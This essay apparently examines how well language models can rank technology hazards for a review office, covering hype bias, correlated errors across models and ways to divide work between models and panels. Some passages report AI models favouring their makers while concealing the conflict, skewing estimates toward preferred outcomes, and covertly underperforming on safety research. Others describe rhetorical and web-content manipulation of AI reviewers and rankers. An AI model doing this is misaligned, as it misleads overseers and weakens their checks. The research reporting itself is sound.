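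Even moderate exaggeration of a famous technology's risk can cause a more dangerous but obscure one to be passed over. Suppose an office can review only one of two technologies. Either could cause a loss of $1 billion, and scrutiny would avert a fifth of it. The obscure technology has a 2% chance of causing the harm and the famous one has a 1% chance, so the expected loss averted by a review (p × L × a) is $4 million for the obscure technology and $2 million for the famous one. If a model triples the famous technology's probability, its estimate rises to $6 million and the office reviews it first. Tripling its expected use, and with it the loss, would have the same effect.

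Attention is sometimes a good guide to which technologies need scrutiny, because people write about technologies that millions use or that have already hurt someone. A model's ratings show hype mirroring only if they still rise with attention when the evidence of danger and the number of people exposed stay the same.

### What 11 models expect of AI

The most thorough test concerns AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the same tasks to 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. They first asked 100 open-ended questions about what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the five-item lists the models gave, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study and start-ups, but only 41% of those about investment. Nobody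 knows what the right share would be, and asking for the current "top" or "most promising" options, as these questions did, makes models recommend AI more often.

The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with actual salaries. Trabelsi and colleagues took 1,002 AI jobs from US government records and matched them with 1,002 other jobs that had the same occupation code, state, industry, year and wage level. The models estimated each salary from the job title and a few other details. They overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0% on average and for the other jobs by 3.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Every model showed a gap in this direction, ranging from 4.6 to 18.9 points.

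To isolate the effect of the job title, the researchers swapped the titles within 495 matched pairs of jobs and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more according to the records.

These figures may exaggerate the bias. The records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation, place and level of experience. Employers can pay more than this, and if they pay extra for AI skills, the models' higher estimates for AI jobs are partly right. The models also didn't see the wage level used for matching, and an AI title may be a fair clue that a job is senior.

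A third experiment avoids both problems. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes awarded in a year, and they overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than similar computing programmes. The comparison programmes were also high-tech, so a general bias towards high technology would not explain this. However, about a third of the programmes awarded no credentials that year, and the excess was only 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year.

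Findings about salaries and degrees are weak evidence of how models judge hazards. The models also had no search tool and did little or no reasoning, so a system that reads evidence before it answers might be less biased, or more biased if the evidence is promotional. A study of AI alone can't show that models favour technologies in proportion to their publicity, because they may simply favour AI.

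### Ratings of danger

The evidence on much-discussed dangers is mixed. *Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis, compared answers from OpenAI's GPT models with expert ratings in a 2023 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and found that the models systematically overstated the effects of climate change. Cybersecurity is also often in the news, but five models in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) rated its risks lower than human experts did. SaferAI's simulated experts also gave a lower total for ransomware than real experts did. The human experts in these cybersecurity studies may have overrated the dangers of their own field, so neither result shows that the models were wrong. Still, the results are some evidence that publicity doesn't always inflate a model's estimates.

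A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the effect of wording. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote several Chinese headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events and asked four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to rate each event's severity from 1 to 5. Compared with a neutral headline, one with emotional wording and an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. The average severity ratings of the four AI products in Fröhling and colleagues' study differed by at most 0.19 points on a scale of the same length.

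Real headlines had a smaller effect. In 29 pairs of published headlines, the manipulative one raised severity by 0.19 to 0.54 points. When the models read the full article along with the headline, the shift in the main experiment shrank by 54 to 80%. An office that lets a model sort news by headline alone therefore takes an avoidable risk, especially with technology news. Zhou and Zhang classified 15.5% of technology headlines as using suspense, threats or several manipulative devices at once, about twice the share for finance.

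Models also favour certain kinds of text when recommending what people should read. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports that the share of news and social-concern posts was 27.6 percentage points higher among the social media posts that models recommended than among those they passed over. The models also tended to prefer longer, more negative and less conversational posts. A model with these preferences could easily pass over a worker's casual remark about a dusty workshop.

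Models can also make a hazard that nobody has studied sound less neglected than it is. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 open research questions taken from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six frontier systems in the study had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between these two rates. An office that asked about dust from a new material might get a summary of loosely related papers and conclude that someone was already working on the problem. Zyskind raised Astra's plain statements to 95% with a fairly simple method, which built a fixed answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited.

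### Promotional text and deliberate influence

Models that score research papers respond to how confidently the authors write. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 machine-learning papers while preserving the scientific content. Five models then scored the papers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in score from the original, across all rewriters, reviewers and prompts.

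| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Vocabulary and sentence complexity | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered their scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to the rewriting. The rewriters could alter captions, tables and the presentation of results, and the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations and code, so some rewrites may have changed more than style.

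The penalty for caution matters in triage because early warnings are usually tentative. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found a similar penalty of 0.39 points with two models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1. Attributing a paper to a low-prestige institution lowered its score by 0.72 points, and a high-prestige label raised it by 0.25. Together, the caution and prestige effects could lead models to score a careful report from an obscure laboratory too low and a well-funded company's announcement too high.

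The association is smaller in ordinary published work. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, analysed about 99,000 journal articles submitted to a UK research assessment. Abstracts that explicitly claimed novelty received ChatGPT scores 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale, depending on the broad field. Some of those articles may really have been more original, so the claims may not have caused the higher scores.

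Companies already tailor web pages to influence chatbots' recommendations, according to industry reports cited in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). The paper also cites research in which authoritative language, quotations and statistics affected whether a source appeared in an AI system's answers. But *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) describes other work in which relevance to the query mattered much more than authoritative language or scientific references.

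*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding text to the product pages an AI search system retrieves can change the order in which it lists the products. *E-GEO* (2025) describes a rewriting strategy that worked across different products and search systems, which suggests that using a second model would not always protect an office.

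These tests covered shopping recommendations, where sellers want their products ranked first. When a model ranks technologies by hazard, a company that fears a safety review could publish reassuring pages about its technology to lower its rank, and a rival could publish alarming pages to raise it. Neither tactic seems to have been tested on a hazard ranking.

### Judging AI and its makers

An office that assesses new technologies will often have to assess AI systems, and the model it uses may come from the company under review. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested how 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. They registered their method in advance and adjusted for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was in general. On their measure of partiality, a score of 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable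 to its own maker and entirely unfavourable to the others.

| Maker | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

In one example, a user gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked if this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no and called the accusation an unsubstantiated claim by a competitor. That answer is defensible, and a reader could not tell from it alone that the model was partial. Four makers' models showed clear partiality, and in each case the newest model was the least partial. This may reflect real progress, coincidence, or newer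 models being better at detecting tests.

Partiality can also affect the probabilities that models give. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimate. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than the other models.

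In one experiment, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and were told that an answer on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. The threshold was each model's usual answer, so about half of its estimates should have fallen on each side. For Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90% fell on the side that triggered the donation, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. The estimates a model gives an office also have consequences, because a high probability leads to a review. If the model treats a review as a good outcome, it may give a higher estimate for that reason alone.

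A model's reputation affected ratings even when the content was the same. In another of their tests, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI graded answers that one model had written but that were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to answers labelled as the work of more capable models. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

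A model's preference for its own company depends partly on what the model has been told about itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred the company linked to whichever identity the researchers assigned them, even when it was false. An office could easily check for this by assigning the model a different identity and seeing if the ranking changes.

Models can be optimistic about AI's prospects and still take its dangers seriously. The 2026 survey of 241 models mentioned earlier found that they put existential risk from AI at 10%. A separate concern is that a model may do poor work without saying so. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. According to the news outlet Transformer, OpenAI had acknowledged when the model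 came out that it would probably be unable to catch deliberate underperformance of this kind. Nobody has shown that the problem extends to triage, but an office that asks a model to assess AI systems should not assume that the model is performing at its best.

### Fashion in human panels

The models in CUSP predicted that advances would come later than they did, whereas a forecaster that believed promotional announcements should expect them too early. The choice of events may explain the late predictions, however. Kousha and Thelwall also cite evidence that different models give relatively high scores to different research topics. If publicity alone determined the scores, models trained on much the same text should favour much the same topics.

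The conservation panellists' preference for familiar topics suggests that human panels follow fashion too. *Hype or not?* (2025) cites research showing that promotional and confident language can bias people's evaluation of science. But *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026), a study of 124,000 reviews for a machine-learning conference, found no significant effect of promotional words. An initial analysis had suggested a penalty for using them, but 72% of the supposed hype words turned out to be standard vocabulary.

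Zhou and Zhang tested people and models on the same headlines. Replacing a neutral verb with a negative one raised 20 people's ratings of how misleading the headlines were by an average of 0.76 points, and the four models' ratings by 0.33 to 1.06 points. The human sample was small, but the results give no reason to think that people are immune to such wording or that models are much more susceptible.

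### A study of hype in hazard rankings

Researchers could start by comparing ratings with news coverage. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) does something similar for landslides, using independent records to find countries that get more or less news coverage than their landslides would justify. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares how often models mention political issues with how often the news does. For technologies, experts could rate perhaps 200 from anonymous summaries of the evidence, and a model could rate the same technologies by name. The researchers would then fit

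r = α + β × e + γ × m

where r is the model's hazard rating, e is the experts' rating, m is the logarithm of the number of news stories, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. A positive γ would mean that the model gives well-covered technologies higher hazard ratings than the experts' assessment explains. This would be suggestive but not conclusive. Expert ratings are imprecise, and if dangerous technologies really do get more coverage, m would pick up some of the danger that the experts missed.

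An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could invent 100 technologies, so that no model has read about them, and write a file on each describing the evidence of harm and the expected number of users. They would then randomly add admiring articles to some files, alarming articles to others and nothing to the rest. The articles would contain no new facts. Each model would estimate p and L for every technology and choose 20 for review. The most useful result would be how many of the 20 most dangerous technologies are no longer chosen when the articles are about other technologies.

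Tests with invented technologies can measure only the influence of text that a model reads during the task. To measure the influence of its training, researchers would have to use real technologies and show the model each file with and without the technology's name, much as Trabelsi and colleagues swapped job titles. The model may recognise some technologies even without their names, so the researchers should ask it to guess each missing name and analyse the correctly guessed cases separately. Human experts should rate the same files, because an office needs to know whether hype affects the model more than it affects the panel the model would replace.

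## Do different models miss the same hazards?

An office that distrusts one model gains from asking a second only if the second catches hazards that the first misses. A correlated blind spot is a hazard that several reviewers miss because they share information or habits of judgment. Nobody appears to have measured whether different models miss the same hazards, but models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes on forecasts, estimates and multiple-choice questions. It is hard to say how similar those mistakes are, because some of the most striking figures partly reflect how researchers calculated them.

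### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that an algorithm can be more accurate than the people it replaces and still leave all its users worse off. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes, whereas separate evaluators would make separate mistakes.

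An invented example shows how this could happen in triage. One technology is dangerous, and two offices can each review one technology. An office's own expert ranks the dangerous one first 60% of the time and otherwise ranks it too low to be reviewed. A model shared by both offices ranks it first 80% of the time and otherwise also ranks it too low. The second office can't review the same technology as the first. The table shows how often an office finds the danger itself.

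| The other office uses | This office uses the model | This office uses its expert |
|---|---|---|
| Its expert | 56% | 42% |
| The model | 40% | 36% |

For instance, an office that uses its expert while a rival uses the model finds the danger 60% of the time when it goes first. When it goes second, it succeeds only if the model misses the danger and the expert finds it, which happens 20% × 60% = 12% of the time. The average of the two cases is 36%.

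Each office does better with the model, whatever the other office does, so both adopt it. Each then finds the danger 40% of the time, and together they find it 80% of the time. If both had kept their experts, each would have found it 42% of the time, and together they would have found it 84% of the time. If one had used the model and the other an expert, together they would have found it 92% of the time.

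This trap depends on each office caring only about its own discoveries. Firms compete for candidates, but a regulator should mostly want somebody to find the danger. An office with that aim would keep its expert once it learned the other office had adopted the model.

The loss is also often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, with three candidates, the shared algorithm reduced the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms pursuing their own interests always achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided that every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly.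 Without that condition, the loss has no limit. A model that consistently ranked an unfamiliar hazard below harmless but famous technologies would violate the condition.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of hazards, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The table below shows the results if each reviewer misses 20% of the hazards. The last column uses the earlier example, in which 10 of 1,000 technologies are hazardous and a single reviewer misses 2 of them.

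| Correlation of misses | Hazards both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Hazardous technologies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 2 |

An office that follows up whatever either reviewer flags must also follow up both reviewers' false flags. In that example, one reviewer flags 99 harmless technologies. Two would flag 188 between them if their false flags were unrelated, and fewer if they tended to flag the same harmless technologies.

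### A correlation of 0.77

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports that different models' forecasting errors were highly correlated, which would suggest that a second model adds almost nothing. Spiro gave 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since replaced by newer models. Each model saw a question and its background and replied with a single probability. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs at about 0.75, for an average of 0.77.

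The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers. Spiro therefore removed the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with near certainty, and the average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research.

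The 0.77 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the two errors in each pair contain the same outcome. When an unlikely event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, however the forecasters arrived at their numbers. Errors therefore correlate even when the forecasts have nothing to do with each other. If the forecasts are also unrelated to the outcome, the correlation between the errors is

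variance of outcomes / (variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes)

If 28% of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of about 0.20. If the forecasts have a variance of 0.05, two forecasters who picked their numbers independently and at random would have errors with a correlation of 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, which is higher than the correlation between the errors of Spiro's models.

Skilled forecasters' errors can also be strongly correlated. If two calibrated forecasters have the same variances and their information is related only through the outcome, their errors have a variance of 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 and a covariance of 0.1125, so the correlation is 0.75. Their Brier scores would be 0.15, close to Claude's 0.161.

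These variances are only illustrative. If the models' forecasts had a variance of 0.10, random forecasters would reach only 0.67, and 0.77 would be stronger evidence that the models' forecasts were related. So the figure doesn't show that the models were independent either. A fair test would compare it with the same figure for pairs of people who answered the same 568 questions, because their errors would also depend on the same outcomes. Spiro's human range comes from other research, not from these questions.

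Another solution is to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, so that every question in a group has the same outcome. That would also be closer to what triage requires, because the joint-miss formula applies only to technologies that are hazardous. For the same reason, an office can't use 0.77 as its ρ.

### Whether people have picked up the models' errors

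Correlated errors would do more damage if people copied them. In a second study, Spiro looked for such copying in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. It compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models, but both had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points, which could easily be chance.

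This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found, and the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them. The second forecast also came only a few months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have used it much. The models whose influence Spiro tested did not exist yet.

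A third study compared the subjects on which models and people went wrong. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's average errors across five categories correlated strongly with the models' (0.87). Both overestimated the probability of technology events by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. That is plausible, but a correlation over five categories is fragile, and the technology figure for people rests on 16 questions. Shared outcomes are also a problem here, because people and models will both look too optimistic about technology if few of those 16 events happened. After ChatGPT the correlation was −0.28, but some categories then had as few as six questions, and the change could easily be due to chance, according to a statistical test.

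Evidence from programming suggests that people can use the same tools without adopting the same ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied entries to data science contests on Kaggle. As AI assistants spread, the wording of contestants' code became more alike, but Burtch found no sign that their approaches did.

### The same wrong answers

Studying shared mistakes with multiple-choice tests avoids Spiro's problem, because two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two large collections of models' answers to such tests.

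| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend in 130 models, comparing only models of similar ability from different developers. If the trend has continued, today's frontier models may make more similar errors than the older models in these studies.

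Some pairs of models gave unexpectedly similar wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An office that chose those two for variety would have gained almost none.

The random baseline is too low, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Test writers include plausible mistakes on purpose, and people choose them too. The measure also doesn't apply directly to missed hazards. There is only one way to miss a hazard, so two models that both miss it always agree. The table doesn't show how often both models are wrong at once, which an office needs to know.

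Kim and colleagues used models to judge other models' answers, a test more directly relevant to an office that has one model check another. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

### Errors in rough estimates

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) provide the best measurement for an office that needs to estimate the size of a loss, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After they corrected for this, different models' errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. The correction also removes much of the effect of a shared true answer, so these figures are more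 trustworthy than Spiro's 0.77.

Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by only 1.7% in the median case. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. The usual formula for how many independent estimates N correlated ones are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

In one study, errors typically correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Letting copies of a model debate for three rounds removed 93% of their disagreement but barely changed their shared error. Teams of five different models of similar accuracy had errors 6.6% smaller than teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters,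 so they were far weaker than frontier models, and the study did not compare them with humans.

Stronger models also give similar forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, all since superseded, on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then looked for the best combination of five forecasts, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the best score by 1.7 points, although it was only third best on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and give no confidence intervals, so Grok's advantage may be partly luck.

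Averaging models' forecasts can't reduce error much when the models agree, because the squared error of the average forecast equals the models' average squared error minus their average squared distance from that forecast. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for 104 football matches correlated at 0.94, and averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047. Similar forecasts are not necessarily wrong, and these models may have agreed because they knew which teams were stronger. They may also have read the same predictions, since Paleka and colleagues point out that training data and search results can contain human forecasts for a model to copy.

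### Hard for everyone, or hard only for models?

Two reviewers can miss the same hazards simply because some hazards are hard to spot. Suppose that 80 of 100 hazards are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other 20 are hard, and each reviewer misses 80% of those. Each reviewer therefore misses 20 in total. Even if one reviewer missing a given hazard doesn't affect whether the other misses it, both will miss the same 13 hazards on average, and their misses will have a correlation of 0.56.

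Researchers disagree about whether to count this as shared error. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two collections that Kim and colleagues had used, this time accounting for question difficulty. They used a standard method from educational testing to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the model's ability and the question's difficulty, then checked whether models still agreed more than those chances implied. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

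But the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the analysis will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, even though those models probably have much in common. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's could not. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any correlation.

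Jo and colleagues therefore reach no verdict on the HELM models, which may be independent or may be too alike for the test to tell. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that matched who built them better than what they were good at. From this, the researchers conclude that these models share some errors.

In the example above, the office misses 13 hazards whichever side of this dispute is right, but the dispute affects what the office should do about them. Replacing one of the models with a person might catch most of the 20 hard hazards if they are hard only for models, but it won't help much if they are hard for everybody. The most useful baseline for an office is therefore human performance on the same hazards. Jo and colleagues note that a human baseline requires choosing which people to compare with. For an office, those people are the panel it would otherwise use.

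### Hazards that are missing from the data

Some blind spots come from gaps in what every model has read. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a single dataset can produce several models that rarely all fail on the same case. It distinguishes two causes of failure. One is random choices in training, which can make some runs turn out badly even when the data contain enough information. Retraining with new random choices can then help, and under certain conditions the chance that every run fails shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. The other cause is that the data lack the relevant cases, which retraining cannot supply.

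Suppose one record in 100 concerns a rare kind of hazard. A data set of 100 records then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no example of it, in which case all the models trained on that data set can miss the hazard. With 300 records, the chance falls to 5%. Three models trained on separate sets of 100 records also have a 5% chance of all lacking an example. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data can fix this, and warn that running several models "provides false security" unless independent data back them up. Their proofs concern simple yes/no classifiers, not language models, but frontier models learn from much of the same public text.

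So the correlation between two models isn't enough to predict how well ten would do. With the easy and hard hazards described above, ten models would together miss only about 2%. Suppose instead that every model misses the same 13% of hazards because nothing it has read contains any trace of them, and that each model also misses a random 8% of the rest. One model would again miss about 20%, and two together would miss 13.6%, almost the same as two in the first case, but ten together would still miss 13%.

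Asbestos was once a hazard of this second kind. In 1906, nobody had followed up Montague Murray's warning about it, so ten models trained on the medical literature of the time would all have had the same gap in their knowledge.

### From test questions to missed hazards

The closest evidence at most suggests that different models miss the same hazards. In the studies described earlier, three models listed almost no environmental consequences of AI products, and two other models misread the same question about ransomware payments. These are only a few cases, and the researchers were not looking for shared omissions.

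Correlations between models' errors on rough estimates suggest how often two reviewers would miss the same hazard. Suppose a reviewer misses a hazard whenever it underestimates the risk by more than some amount, and the errors follow a bell curve. If two reviewers each miss 20% of hazards and their errors correlate at 0.65, as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, their misses correlate at about 0.41. Both would then miss between 10 and 11% of all hazards, so the second would catch nearly half of what the first missed. This is a rough guide because frontier models may differ from small ones, and estimating hazards may differ from estimating general quantities.

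Measuring the overlap directly would not be difficult. Researchers could take perhaps 200 confirmed hazards, give several models and several experts the evidence available before each hazard became known, and count the hazards that both members of each pair missed. If every reviewer missed 20%, two reviewers whose misses were independent would both miss about 8 of the 200, while two whose misses had a correlation of 0.6 would both miss about 27. The known-answer problem would remain for the models, so the hazards would have to be recent or obscure. Pairs of one model and one expert would be the most informative because they would show whether experts catch what models miss.

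Human committees also have shared blind spots. The biosecurity experts and the superforecasters were both wrong about AI and virology, as the experts of 1976 were about swine flu. The people in the study of AI products overlooked environmental risks, as the model did. Panel members often have similar training and read the same journals.

The mathematical models that people build also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the COVID-19 forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined. The combined forecast achieved a 34% improvement, whereas unbiased forecasts with unrelated errors would have achieved 97%. Most of the forecasts came from a few families of similar models.

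People may still have an advantage when they bring different knowledge and respond to each other. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that a crowd of models performed much worse than a prediction market, in which traders who know the subject bet repeatedly and react to new information. The paper argues that this is compatible with an earlier study in which a crowd of models matched a panel of people, because those people answered separately and had no special stake in being right. A safety panel that meets once a year falls somewhere between these two human groups, so likening it to the best human crowds would overstate its accuracy.

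### Many agencies, few models

At present, one country's agency can catch a hazard that another's overlooks. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, five years before Britain decided to. If ten agencies each missed 20% of hazards independently, all ten would miss about one hazard in ten million. Real agencies are far less independent than that because they read much of the same science. But if all ten relied on one model that missed 20% of hazards, they would all miss the same 20%.

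Two agencies that buy screening tools from different companies may still miss the same hazards, because both tools could run on the same frontier model without the agencies knowing. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) propose that systems built from shared components, such as data or an underlying model, tend to fail the same people.

Kim and colleagues simulated something similar in hiring. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random from a set of 20, used it to rank 60 résumés for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, just as most of the technologies that every agency ignores will be harmless. *Monoculture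 or Multiplicity*, a study of 50 models on six prediction tasks, found real similarity between models but few people whom every model rejected.

The quality of the models also matters, not just their variety. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a full job market, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from five companies, although these made more similar errors than models picked at random. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. Agencies could likewise do better with several good models whose errors overlap than with a more varied set that includes poor ones, as the weak result of the 274-bot forecasting team suggests. Giving copies of one model different personas is cheaper, but it has produced little useful variety so far.

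Officials may find a shared failure hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that it can look exactly like genuine agreement, since every system confidently reaches the same conclusion and none raises a problem. An agency will reasonably take clearance by ten others as strong evidence that a technology is safe, but it has learned little more than one model's opinion if all ten asked the same model.

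Agencies with the same ranking may also repeat each other's work. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the second firm has to move down the list because the first has already hired the top candidate. But an agency can review a technology that another agency is already reviewing, and may not know it is doing so. Ten agencies with time for 20 reviews each could examine 200 technologies between them, but if each takes the top 20 from the same list, they will examine only 20.

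## Ways to divide the work between models and people

Any model will sometimes miss a hazard, so an office has to decide whether anyone else will be in a position to notice. It can divide the work in four main ways:

- the model alone decides which technologies to review;
- the model removes items, and a panel judges the rest;
- a panel judges everything, and the model may add items but never remove them;
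- the model and a panel judge everything separately, and someone else reviews the disagreements.

If the model decides alone, or removes items before the panel sees them, nobody sees the hazards it misses. A panel that judges every item may still catch those hazards, but it has far more to read.

### The four arrangements in numbers

In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 technologies are hazardous. Suppose the model and the panel each flag 80% of the hazardous technologies and 10% of the harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A second, equally accurate panel settles disagreements.

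| Arrangement | Technologies the panel reads | Technologies flagged | Hazards among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 107 | 8.0 |
| Model removes items first | 107 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Model only adds items | 1,000 | 198 | 9.6 |
| Separate judgements | 1,000, and the second panel reads 181 | 37 | 9.0 |

Having the model remove items first loses the most hazards, because a hazard then reaches the final list only if both the model and the panel keep it. The differences shrink if the model and the panel tend to miss the same hazards. If their misses had a correlation of 0.4, the final list would include 7.0 hazards if the model removed items and 9.0 if it added them.

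An office with time for only 20 reviews can examine as many hazards with the long list of 198 technologies as with the short list of 16. The long list includes those 16, and the office knows which they are because both the model and the panel flagged them. It can review them first, which covers 6.4 hazards, and keep the other names on file. If it instead drew 20 technologies at random from the long list, they would include only one hazard. The main advantage of letting the model remove items is that the panel reads 107 documents instead of 1,000.

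### How they have worked in practice

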